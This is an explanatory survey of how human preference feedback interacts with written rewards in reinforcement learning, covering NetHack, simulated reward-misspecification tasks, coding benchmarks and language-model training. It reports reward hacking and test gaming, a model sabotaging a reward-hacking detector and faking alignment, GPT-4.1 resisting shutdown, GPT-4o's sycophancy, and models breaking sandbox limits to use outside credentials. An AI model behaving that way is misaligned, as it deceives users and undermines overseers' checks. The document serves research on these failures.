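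The researchers changed the success check and the preference prompt separately. In the oracle-sober version of the task, success counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards could still complete this version, though less often than the original, which shows that the added preferences could also help with the intended solution. In another test, the researchers kept the faulty check but reworded the Llama 2 prompt without changing its meaning much. The agent then went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference on the ordinary score task. The faulty check therefore made the trick possible, but whether the agent learned it depended on details of the preference reward.

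The name fits the experiment only loosely, because the oracle reward alone produced no successful behaviour that could count as aligned. That reward was already flawed without the preferences. If an agent could find the real oracle in 5% of games and a hallucinated one in 30%, the oracle reward alone would give an average of 2.5 points for seeking the real oracle and 15 for hallucinating, so a good enough learner would choose to hallucinate without any help from the preferences. On this reading, the preference reward changed what the agent was able to learn rather than what was best for it to do. The weights on this task support this reading, since α₁ was 0.1 and α₂ was 10. Finding the oracle was therefore worth 500 points, while a favoured message probably added less than one.

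Here the second reward can do harm simply by making the agent more capable, whereas at λ = 3 in the three-policy example, the weighted sum itself ranks the wrong policy first. A designer who tests the native reward alone, sees no hacking and then adds human guidance may wrongly conclude that the native reward is safe. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the agent the same skills through pretraining, remove the preference reward and continue training on the oracle reward alone. If the agent still learned to hallucinate, the loophole and the skills would be enough to cause this.

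*AI Finds A Way* (2026) says the agent in this case discovered a reward hack that earlier algorithms tested in the environment had missed, which fits the view that finding the flaw took a more capable agent. It gives the success rate as 40%, compared with about 30% in the original paper.

Zheng and colleagues extended the method so that it no longer needs recorded games. Their system, ONI, sends messages to a language model while the agent is playing. In its simplest versions, the model labels each message as helpful or unhelpful. In five runs per method, one of these versions matched Motif on every task except the oracle, where it still did well. Zheng and colleagues include the oracle task for completeness and mention that agents can hack it, but they don't report how their own agents solved it. A higher success rate there could therefore mean either better exploration or more hallucination.

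They also compared two sizes of a newer language model, Llama 3.1, in Motif and found no significant difference on the score or oracle tasks. Klissarov and colleagues had found that agents trained with the largest Llama 2 model reached the oracle, real or imagined, much more consistently than those trained with two smaller ones. A model that judges progress better may be more useful to an agent, but a higher success rate on the oracle task does not show better alignment.

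### Who judged, and who decided what counted as success

| | Source of the judgements | How long they influence the agent | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone | People rating actions | Fades in the three methods with a shrinking weight | The native reward |
| Nayak and colleagues | People comparing drives and giving reasons | Throughout training | Reaching the goal without a collision; annotators' choices in a blind test |
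| Klissarov and colleagues | A language model comparing messages | Throughout training | The game's score or task check; the researchers' inspection of behaviour |

The experiments with Proxy Value Propagation tested whether adding the native reward improved an agent trained on human guidance. Most of the comparisons in this section instead start from the native reward, add judgements, and usually score the result on the native task. An improvement then shows that the judgements helped the agent learn that task, which is valuable if the task is the right one to learn.

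TAMER+RL and Motif also include agents trained on the judgements alone, which makes it possible to see what the native reward adds. In TAMER+RL, adding it raised final performance above what the ratings achieved alone, but performance was also measured by the native reward. In Motif, agents that also learned from the game score scored higher but died sooner. Klissarov and colleagues describe the longer-lived agent as closer to how people play. Adding the native reward therefore makes sense when the goal is a high score, but might not when the goal is an agent that plays like a careful person.

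## Experiments with simulated annotators: repairing a flawed reward

Researchers can use a simulated annotator to test what happens when a written reward is wrong, provided that the annotator judges behaviour by a different function from the one the agent trains on. They write a proxy reward to train the agent and a ground-truth reward to generate the labels and measure success. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote a set of these pairs for *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), and later work on reward hacking has reused them.

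### Two rewards for each task

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulators: highway traffic, pandemic rules, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents on the true reward, without using annotators. Some proxies gave part of the goal the wrong weight, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others measured the goal by a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or measured it on only one stretch of road.

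Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used three of these simulators to test a method they call Preference-Based Reward Repair. They replaced Riverraid with a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. Other researchers had designed this grid world in 2017.

| Environment | Ground truth | Proxy | What an agent trained on the proxy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Health, economic and political costs | Leaves out the political cost | Keeps strict lockdowns even when few people are infected |
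| Insulin dosing | The patient's health risk | The cost of insulin and hospital visits | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Highway traffic | Commuting time | Average speed | Blocks the on-ramp with automated cars |
| Tomato grid | Tomatoes watered | Tomatoes that look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered |

Pan and colleagues' version of the insulin task reversed the two rewards' roles. Health risk was the proxy and cost was the ground truth, because a patient with little money may prefer the cheapest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Their larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose. Laidlaw and colleagues made health the ground truth, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues followed them.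 An agent that reduces health risk but raises total cost could therefore count as a reward hacker in Pan and colleagues' study and a success in the other two.

### What happened with more capable agents

Pan and colleagues' main finding in 2022 was that more capable agents often earned less true reward. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. For five of the nine proxy rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a size where the agent switched strategies. In the traffic simulator, for example, small networks let the automated cars merge, while larger ones blocked the on-ramp.

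Other kinds of capability had similar effects. With finer control over acceleration, traffic agents earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In Riverraid, long training lowered the true reward under a proxy that had looked harmless when only network size varied.

Extra capability didn't always do harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the ground truth was the game's score. Agents with larger networks shot less but flew better, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more.

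In most cases of hacking, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated over 30 runs of the trained agent, so checking whether they usually rise together would have missed those cases. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect hacking by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one; guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

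They expected hacking to become more pronounced as models grew, unless researchers found countermeasures. The NetHack agents that learned to hallucinate the oracle fit that expectation, because less skilled agents never found the trick. Laidlaw and colleagues later used these environments to test penalties for departing from a base policy, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used them to test changes to the reward.

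### The proxy plus a learned correction

Preference-Based Reward Repair keeps the proxy and learns what to add to it:

r_repaired(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The correction g is a neural network that takes the state, the action and the next state as input. In each round, the method trains an agent on the current repaired reward and records runs of the agent and of a reference policy. The annotator compares each of the agent's runs with each of the reference policy's runs. The method then refits g to all the comparisons so far and trains a new agent.

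Although the formula looks like a weighted sum, g is fitted only to make the total predict the annotator's choices and has no separate meaning as a human reward. In the three-policy example, adding the native and human returns with equal weight made reckless driving the best policy. A correction fitted to enough comparisons would be about −80, −116 and −150, up to a constant, which turns the native returns of 90, 120 and 140 into the human returns of 10, 4 and −10. The native reward cancels out, and nobody has to choose a weight. Where there are few comparisons, the native reward still matters, and it can reduce the number of labels needed if it is mostly right there.

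The fitting procedure minimises a loss with three terms:

- **Preference loss.** The usual Bradley-Terry loss, which is small when the repaired reward predicts the annotator's choices.
- **Penalty where the proxy was right.** If the proxy ranks two runs in the same order as the annotator, the loss adds the squares of both runs' total corrections.
- **Penalty on the preferred run where the proxy was wrong.** If the proxy ranks the runs in the wrong order, the loss adds the square of the preferred run's correction, but not the other's.

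Suppose the proxy gives a hacked run 12 points and an honest run 8, but the annotator prefers the honest run. Under the proxy, the predicted probability of that preference is sigmoid(8 − 12), or 0.018. A correction of −6 to the hacked run lowers its reward to 6 and raises the probability to sigmoid(2), or 0.88. Adding 6 points to the honest run instead would give the same probability, so the preference loss is the same for both corrections. The third term favors lowering the hacked run, because it adds 36 times its weight to the loss if the honest run is raised and nothing if the hacked run is lowered.

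The choice affects what the agent tries next. Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to a better run that nobody has compared yet. After the hacked run drops to 6, the better run has the highest reward, and the next agent will look for it. If the honest run had risen to 14 instead, the next agent would copy the reference policy.

Lowering rewards suits proxies that reward bad behaviour too highly, the error that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider most common. They start both penalties at a weight of 10 and divide that weight by the number of pairs that the proxy ranks correctly, so the penalties shrink as labels accumulate.

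The method can also stop too early. Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to a decent run, 9 to the best run and 8 to the reference run. The agent settles on the decent run, and the annotator prefers it to the reference run. The proxy already predicted that preference, so nothing pushes the agent towards the best run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a case like this. They also prove that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the labels are error-free and based on regret, and that the comparisons cover every run either policy can produce. Their experiments, however, used noisy labels based on summed rewards.

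### Results in the four environments

The experiments compared reward repair with three main alternatives. The first learned a reward from scratch, with access to runs of the reference policy. The second was a method developed for robots in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025). Like reward repair, it adds a learned correction to an existing reward, but it uses only the preference loss and doesn't systematically compare the agent with a reference policy. The third trained on the unrepaired proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the ground truth to choose the best form and weight of this penalty, an advantage that reward repair didn't have.

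After two rounds, reward repair performed much better than every alternative in the pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, and tied with learning from scratch for the best result in traffic control. It outperformed the reference policy in all four environments.

The original results came from three random seeds, too few for methods whose results vary so much between runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more and averaged the middle five of the nine results. Reward repair then beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round in each environment except traffic. Requiring a significant lead in only one round is a lenient test, but no alternative significantly outperformed reward repair in any round after the first labels.

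The tomato grid shows why the other methods struggled. When the agent learned from scratch, the run with more visits to tomatoes won many of the comparisons. After about 1,800 labels, its reward model rewarded every visit, including repeat visits, so the agent stayed beside one tomato. This is the same mistake as rewarding an agent for waiting on a ladder. The residual method's agent headed for the sprinkler and passed a few tomatoes on the way. Comparisons among its runs raised the reward for those tomatoes, and the agent never explored the other half of the grid.

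Reward repair did worse in every environment when it used only the preference loss. In the tomato grid, the correction learned this way gave extra reward to whatever the reference policy did, so the agent copied that policy instead of looking for more tomatoes. The penalties and the comparison with a reference policy therefore depend on each other.

The quality of the proxy reward mattered more than the quality of the reference policy. Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised network made little difference, although the guarantee of matching the reference is then almost worthless. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the tomato proxy with a random network, reward repair no longer came close to the optimum. They explain this by saying that the method needs a proxy with some information about the goal, and they suggest learning from scratch when no such proxy is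 available.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues froze the repaired rewards and trained new agents on them, some for much longer than during the repair. Results in the traffic and pandemic tasks stayed the same or improved, but in the insulin task the patient's health eventually got worse. They recommend training for the same number of steps as during the repair, because the correction has only dealt with behaviour that agents discovered in that time. Even with that limit, an agent trained with a stronger learning algorithm may reach behaviour that the annotator never judged.

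The method needed fewer labels than learning from scratch, but still a lot for people to provide. Each round took 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task, which compared each of 79 runs with each of 79 others. At a minute per comparison, one round of the pandemic task would take a person more than 100 hours. Asking people to rank or score the 158 runs might be quicker, but the experiments didn't test this.

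### Why plain correction worked for robots

Cao and colleagues got good results from the method that failed in the tomato grid. They tested it on eight simulated tasks with ten seeds each, using labels from a program that knew the true reward. The existing reward came from a simple rule, a language model or demonstrations. A typical rule rewarded the robot for moving its hand towards an object and the object towards its target.

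In a button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward learned from demonstrations stalled at 20% success, while keeping that reward fixed and learning a correction to it reached 100%. Training on the existing rewards alone reached at most 60% in the two tasks where the researchers tried it. Learning a correction also made preference-based training less sensitive to wrong labels. With 10% of labels reversed, a standard preference-based method succeeded 16% of the time, but the same method succeeded 99% of the time when it learned a correction to a hand-written reward. With 15% reversed, the success rates were 2% and 46%.

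Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the robot rewards helped because they already led the robot towards its goal. The sprinkler leads the agent away from most of the tomatoes, so the agent's runs contain little that could correct the mistake.

Even so, Cao and colleagues' method reached 100% on the button task after they reversed the sign of the hand-written reward. Their correction takes the existing reward's value as an input, so it can learn that low values are good. A reversed reward still contains the right information in a consistent form, whereas the sprinkler affects the tomato proxy in only one place.

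The implementations may also differ. Cao and colleagues limit the correction to between −1 and 1 per step and rescale the existing reward to match. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the limit but don't mention rescaling when they describe their version. If the proxy was much larger than the correction, the limit alone could have prevented a full repair.

None of these experiments compared correcting the proxy with taking a plain weighted sum of the proxy and a separately learned human reward. The case for correction therefore rests on the calculation with the three drivers and on the comparisons with learning from scratch.

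### Correcting actions instead of the reward

ICoPro, which Jiang and colleagues built around the margin loss, corrects the action values learned from the flawed reward rather than the reward itself. After each batch of corrections, the agent trains on the corrections alone until it mostly agrees with them, then on the reward and the corrections together. In situations without a label, it also uses the action favoured by a recent copy of itself as a provisional label, which keeps the values from changing too abruptly.

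ICoPro scored 61.5 in the Atari game Boxing with the larger number of corrections. An agent trained on the reward alone scored 2.0, and one trained repeatedly on the corrections alone scored 25.0. The labeller, an agent trained on the same kind of reward, scored 66.1.

The highway experiments are a better test of conflict, because the labeller had trained on a different reward from the learner's. The labeller's reward encouraged speed and lane changes and penalised slow driving and crashes. The learner received one of four simpler versions, the simplest of which only penalised crashes. With 1,500 corrections, ICoPro quickly matched the labeller under all four, while agents trained on the rewards alone were unstable and often ended up driving worse. However, the simpler rewards differed from the labeller's mainly in what they left out, and none of them rewarded anything that the labeller's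 penalised.

ICoPro also remained stable when up to a quarter of the corrections were random. When half were random, it could do significantly better than the labeller that supplied them. But because ICoPro leaves the reward unchanged, a designer who trained a new agent on that reward would need the corrections again, whereas a repaired reward can be reused, at least for a similar amount of training.

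### Learning only what a prior policy lacks

Sometimes there is a working agent but no record of the reward behind it. *MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that such an agent is optimal for some unknown reward r, apart from some randomness in its choices, and that the supervisor wants r plus a missing part. It learns only the missing part, using the times when the supervisor takes over from the agent.

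It can do this without knowing r because the agent's own action probabilities already reflect that reward. In the simplest case, the new policy is

π_new(a) ∝ π_prior(a) · exp(Q_missing(a) / α)

where α sets how random the policy is. This has the same form as the policy for the car behind the lorry, but with the roles reversed. There, people supplied the reference policy and the written reward tilted it. Here, the existing agent is the reference and the supervisor's wishes tilt it.

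The missing reward is a weighted sum of features that the researchers choose, such as whether a car is in the right-hand lane. Suppose the supervisor keeps the car in that lane 90% of the time during takeovers, but the current policy does so only 40% of the time. The method raises the weight on that feature and retrains the policy until the two figures match. It can also count most of the driving before each takeover as approved, which makes the estimates more stable. If the features don't include what the supervisor cares about, the method can't learn it.

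The researchers tested this on highway driving and on a robot arm that pushes a wine bottle. The existing driver changed lanes freely, but the supervisor wanted it to keep right. The robot pushed the bottle at any height, but the supervisor wanted it to push near the bottom. In simulations with eight seeds, the supervisor had to take over for fewer steps on average with MEReQ than with the alternatives before takeovers fell below 5%, 10% or 15% of the time.

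In the simulated bottle task, the expert's policy scored −116 on the expert's reward, MEReQ scored −141, and a method that started from the same agent but inferred the whole reward scored −214. This is good evidence that an existing policy can save human effort when it is mostly right. But learning the missing preference didn't require the agent to unlearn a harmful goal, so this test was milder than the ones with sprinklers and blocked ramps.

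### Who supplied the labels

| Study | Labels in the main experiments | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | A program using the ground-truth reward | None |
| Cao and colleagues | A program using the true reward | 400 comparisons by five volunteers, on one task |
| Jiang and colleagues | Agents trained on written rewards | 500 corrected actions, in tests on Pong and highway driving |
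| Chen and colleagues | Policies trained on a known reward | Takeovers in three trials per method, on two tasks |

The tests with people were encouraging but gave participants little room to disagree with the researchers. Cao and colleagues' method learned faster and succeeded more often than one without an existing reward, but their volunteers saw each clip's total reward on screen while judging it. Although the researchers meant the total only as a rough reference, it may have pulled the labels towards the existing reward. Chen and colleagues told their supervisors to keep the car in the right-hand lane and, in a robot task, to step in when the robot didn't aim for the bottom of the bottle. A low takeover rate therefore shows that the agent learned to follow those instructions.

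In Pong, Jiang and colleagues' agent averaged 7.8 points when it learned from both human corrections and the reward, and −11.3 when it only copied the corrections. It also hit the ball with more of the paddle, while the simulated labeller preferred the corner. The researchers describe this as more human-like, and it is one of the few signs in these studies of a preference that nobody had written down.

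Simulated annotators also judge long runs in ways that people probably wouldn't. In the insulin task, the annotator compared segments of 1,920 five-minute steps, almost a week, and discounted the reward at γ = 0.99 per step, so about 95% of the weight fell on the first 25 hours. A doctor comparing the same segments would be unlikely to ignore a dangerous reading on the fourth day, which had almost no weight in the annotator's comparison.

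Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added random errors to the labels in the tomato grid by raising a setting that makes the simulated annotator less sensitive to differences between runs, though the annotator still had only one goal. Reward repair worked when they changed this setting by 10% but did worse when they doubled the setting, which reduces the annotator's accuracy on a given choice from, for example, 90% to 75%.

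People with different goals would create another problem. Suppose half the annotators prefer the honest run 88% of the time, and the other half prefer the hacked run just as often, perhaps because they are patients who need the cheapest treatment. Over all the labels, each run wins half the time. The best-fitting correction to the hacked run is then −4, which gives both runs 8 points even though nobody in either group considers them equally good.

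## Language models trained on both human preferences and automatic checks

Companies that build language models also combine human guidance with written rewards. After a model learns to predict text, they train it further by reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually comes when the answer is complete. In preference training, the reward is a score from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers, usually minus a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy.

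The same models also train on tasks that a program can check automatically, by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known result or running the model's code against a test suite. The check is like the native reward in that somebody wrote it in advance and it covers only part of what people want. For example, a programmer who asks for a bug fix also wants code her colleagues can read and that doesn't break something elsewhere, and the tests may cover neither.

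### Passing the tests and passing review

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each based on a bug report or request that a developer has since resolved. The model gets the report and the old code but not the tests, and it succeeds if its version passes all the tests. In a real project, a *maintainer* would then review the change and decide whether to merge it into the main code.

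METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The changes came from five models, the newest from September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them again.

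METR divided scores based on maintainers' decisions by that 68% to adjust for noise in the decisions. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. These scores were on average 35 points lower than scores based on the tests before the adjustment, and 24 points lower after it. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

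Maintainers rejected changes mainly for poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the original problem. The complaints about quality show that maintainers care about things the tests don't measure. Some changes passed the tests without fixing the problem, so the tests can also miss failures they are meant to catch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of these false successes among its changes.

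The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do, and suggests that better prompts might fix many of the quality problems. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier to pass. The human standard also isn't fully settled, since maintainers would have sent back about a third of the fixes their own projects had once accepted.

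METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier comparison on 18 tasks from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting problems, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. The reviewers estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task. Four changes are a very small sample, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

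Both studies measure how well a check agrees with people on code that models already write, and neither trained a model on the tests it examined. They therefore resemble the comparisons of rewards with people's rankings more than the experiments on training. Training on a check could widen the gap between the check and people's judgments, because it rewards code that passes even if the code isn't good.

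### Correct code that fails the tests

A test suite can also withhold reward from good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review by engineers of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests required particular implementation details, and in another 26 they covered functions that the problem description didn't mention.

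One task asked for a tool to read Python type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. A model trained with these tests as its reward would do best by guessing or remembering the name the original developer chose.

Some models seem to have memorized some of the tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its engineers had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned that a parameter required by the tests was added to the Django web framework around version 4.1. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

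METR found this much less often. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, while METR looked at failures from a wider range of models. As models improve, they write less bad code, so faulty tests cause a larger share of their remaining failures. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the benchmark, which is a better guide to its overall quality than the 59.4%.

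OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Weak coverage was the most common fault human reviewers chose in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents. By then the best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% were sound, the broken tasks it passed must have made up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

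### A check built from maintainers' judgements

A better check could include more of what maintainers look for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also listed the faults that would stop them merging a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero, and other changes earn points for meeting weighted criteria.

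Ordinary tests cover some of the criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed doesn't detect the bug. The developers also tested the grader by trying to write bad solutions that it would pass and good solutions that it would fail.

In one task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. The program printed the same text either way, but the shortcut would break if someone later changed where warnings go. The maintainer considered the shortcut a reason not to merge, although no test of the program's current behaviour could have revealed it.

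Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger tasks and puts more weight on requirements the agent must infer, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the report mentions only one.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
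| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best score to 49.1%, according to Anthropic's figures in Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points in the older version to 28 in the new one. This might mean models differ more in handling unstated requirements than in following instructions, but the tasks also became larger, so we can't tell from the scores alone.

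These scores are weighted averages on tasks chosen to be hard, so 49% doesn't mean maintainers would merge half of a model's ordinary work. People with good judgement wrote FrontierCode's criteria, and it would be a better proxy to train on than a plain test suite. But a model trained on it could still learn to exploit a gap in the criteria or a weakness in the language model that applies them.

### How DeepSeek-R1 combined the two

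*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, gives the formulas for a mixture of checks and preferences. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero on checks alone, with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the checks did not penalize either problem.

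For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a *language-consistency reward*, equal to the share of words in the target language. The reward slightly lowered performance in an experiment comparing training with and without it, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

One would expect adding the two rewards to reduce accuracy. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a correct answer, plus the fraction of its words that are in English. On a hard problem, it is right 60% of the time when it mixes languages and keeps 70% of its words in English, so its expected reward is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. If it uses only English, it is right 55% of the time and its expected reward is 0.55 + 1 = 1.55. The combined reward is therefore higher for English, even though the check alone rewards mixing more. The model loses five percentage points of accuracy, which may be worthwhile for a reader who has to follow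 the reasoning.

The weights in DeepSeek's formula also don't fix how much each reward influences training. The algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 answers to each question and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model gives 16 answers to an easy question, half entirely in English and half 96% English. If all 16 are correct, the accuracy reward is the same for every answer and cancels out. The standard deviation of the rewards is then 0.02, and dividing by it turns the 0.04 difference in language consistency into an advantage gap of 2. On a harder question, where half the answers of each kind are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and the same difference in language produces a gap of only 0.08. A small preference can therefore dominate training on questions that the model already answers correctly.

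R1's second round of reinforcement learning also used learned preference rewards. DeepSeek writes the total reward as a sum of reasoning, general and language rewards, but the first two mostly apply to different questions. Automatic checks score answers to maths and code questions, while a reward model for either helpfulness or safety scores answers to general questions. The reasoning and general rewards therefore conflict mainly because they train the same network, and seldom because a single answer has to satisfy both.

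As in the NetHack experiments, some of the preferences came from a language model instead of people. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. The safety model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

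DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. It used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks for the same reason. R1-Zero, by comparison, trained on checks alone for 10,400 steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives another reason for adding preferences late: the model's reasoning skills are fragile at first and need to be well established.

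The two explanations suggest different remedies. If hacking is the problem, collecting fresh labels during training might make a longer preference phase safe, as it did in the Atari experiments. If the reasoning skills are fragile, the order of the phases matters even with a perfect reward model. DeepSeek's final training run used only one order, so its results can't distinguish between the explanations.

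### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days and later explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. It also changed the use of memory and included newer training data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

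A weighted sum can produce this pattern, as the example with the three drivers suggests. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 to the flattering answer's score. The candid answer is still ahead by 0.6 after any one change and by 0.2 after any two. With all three, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2, so a company that tested the changes one at a time would miss the problem.

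OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop it either. Automatic evaluations and trials with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight, and none of the tests it used to decide on a release was specifically for sycophancy. User trials were unlikely to reveal the problem if the users liked being agreed with. *RLHS* found a similar difference between users' satisfaction at the time and their ratings of the same help in hindsight.

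This case shows that two kinds of human feedback can conflict. A user's rating of an answer she has just received measures something different from a considered judgement of whether the answer was good for her. The case doesn't show a conflict between preferences and automatic checks, because OpenAI doesn't say how much of its main reward came from either.

### Reward hacking in production training

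A model trained on an automatic check can also learn more than how to pass it. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests can fail. This information was either in documents added to its training text or in the prompt. They then trained the model in coding environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks, and it learned to use them.

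The effects spread well beyond coding tests, to behaviour that had never earned the model any reward during training. The model cooperated with people who had malicious aims, reasoned about harmful goals of its own, and sometimes faked agreement with its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own project, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

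Later preference training repaired only part of the damage. Training on standard chat-style questions taught the model to behave well in tests that resembled a chat, but the model remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which it uses tools and works through many steps. The preference data contained nothing like those tasks. Anyone who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the preference training had worked.

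Three remedies were effective. The first was to prevent the cheating, for example by closing the loopholes or penalising their use. The second was to broaden the preference training to include agentic tasks. The third was *inoculation prompting*, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With this prompting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

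MacDiarmid and colleagues explain the third result by what the model learned from its original training text. In that text, cheating goes together with other bad behaviour, so a model that learns to cheat against instructions also becomes more like a character who would behave badly in other ways. Permission to cheat weakens that link but doesn't fix the reward. The inoculated model still passes tests without doing the work, so a company that wants working code also needs one of the other remedies.

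*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), supports the finding that training a model to cheat can lead to other kinds of misbehavior. They fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of mostly harmless cheating, such as filling a poem with words the grader was looking for. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects and, in some tests, tried to avoid being shut down. But the models learned from written examples rather than by discovering tricks through a reward, so the study doesn't replicate Anthropic's training experiment.

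The misalignment by composition in NetHack came from adding a second reward to a faulty check. In Anthropic's experiment, a faulty check was enough to cause misalignment once the model knew how to exploit it, and later training on preferences partly corrected the problem. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers gave the model that knowledge and chose environments they knew were vulnerable.

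### Current models

Anthropic tested how often its recent models break limits to finish a task, using more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. The models could solve most of the tasks only by getting around those limits. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

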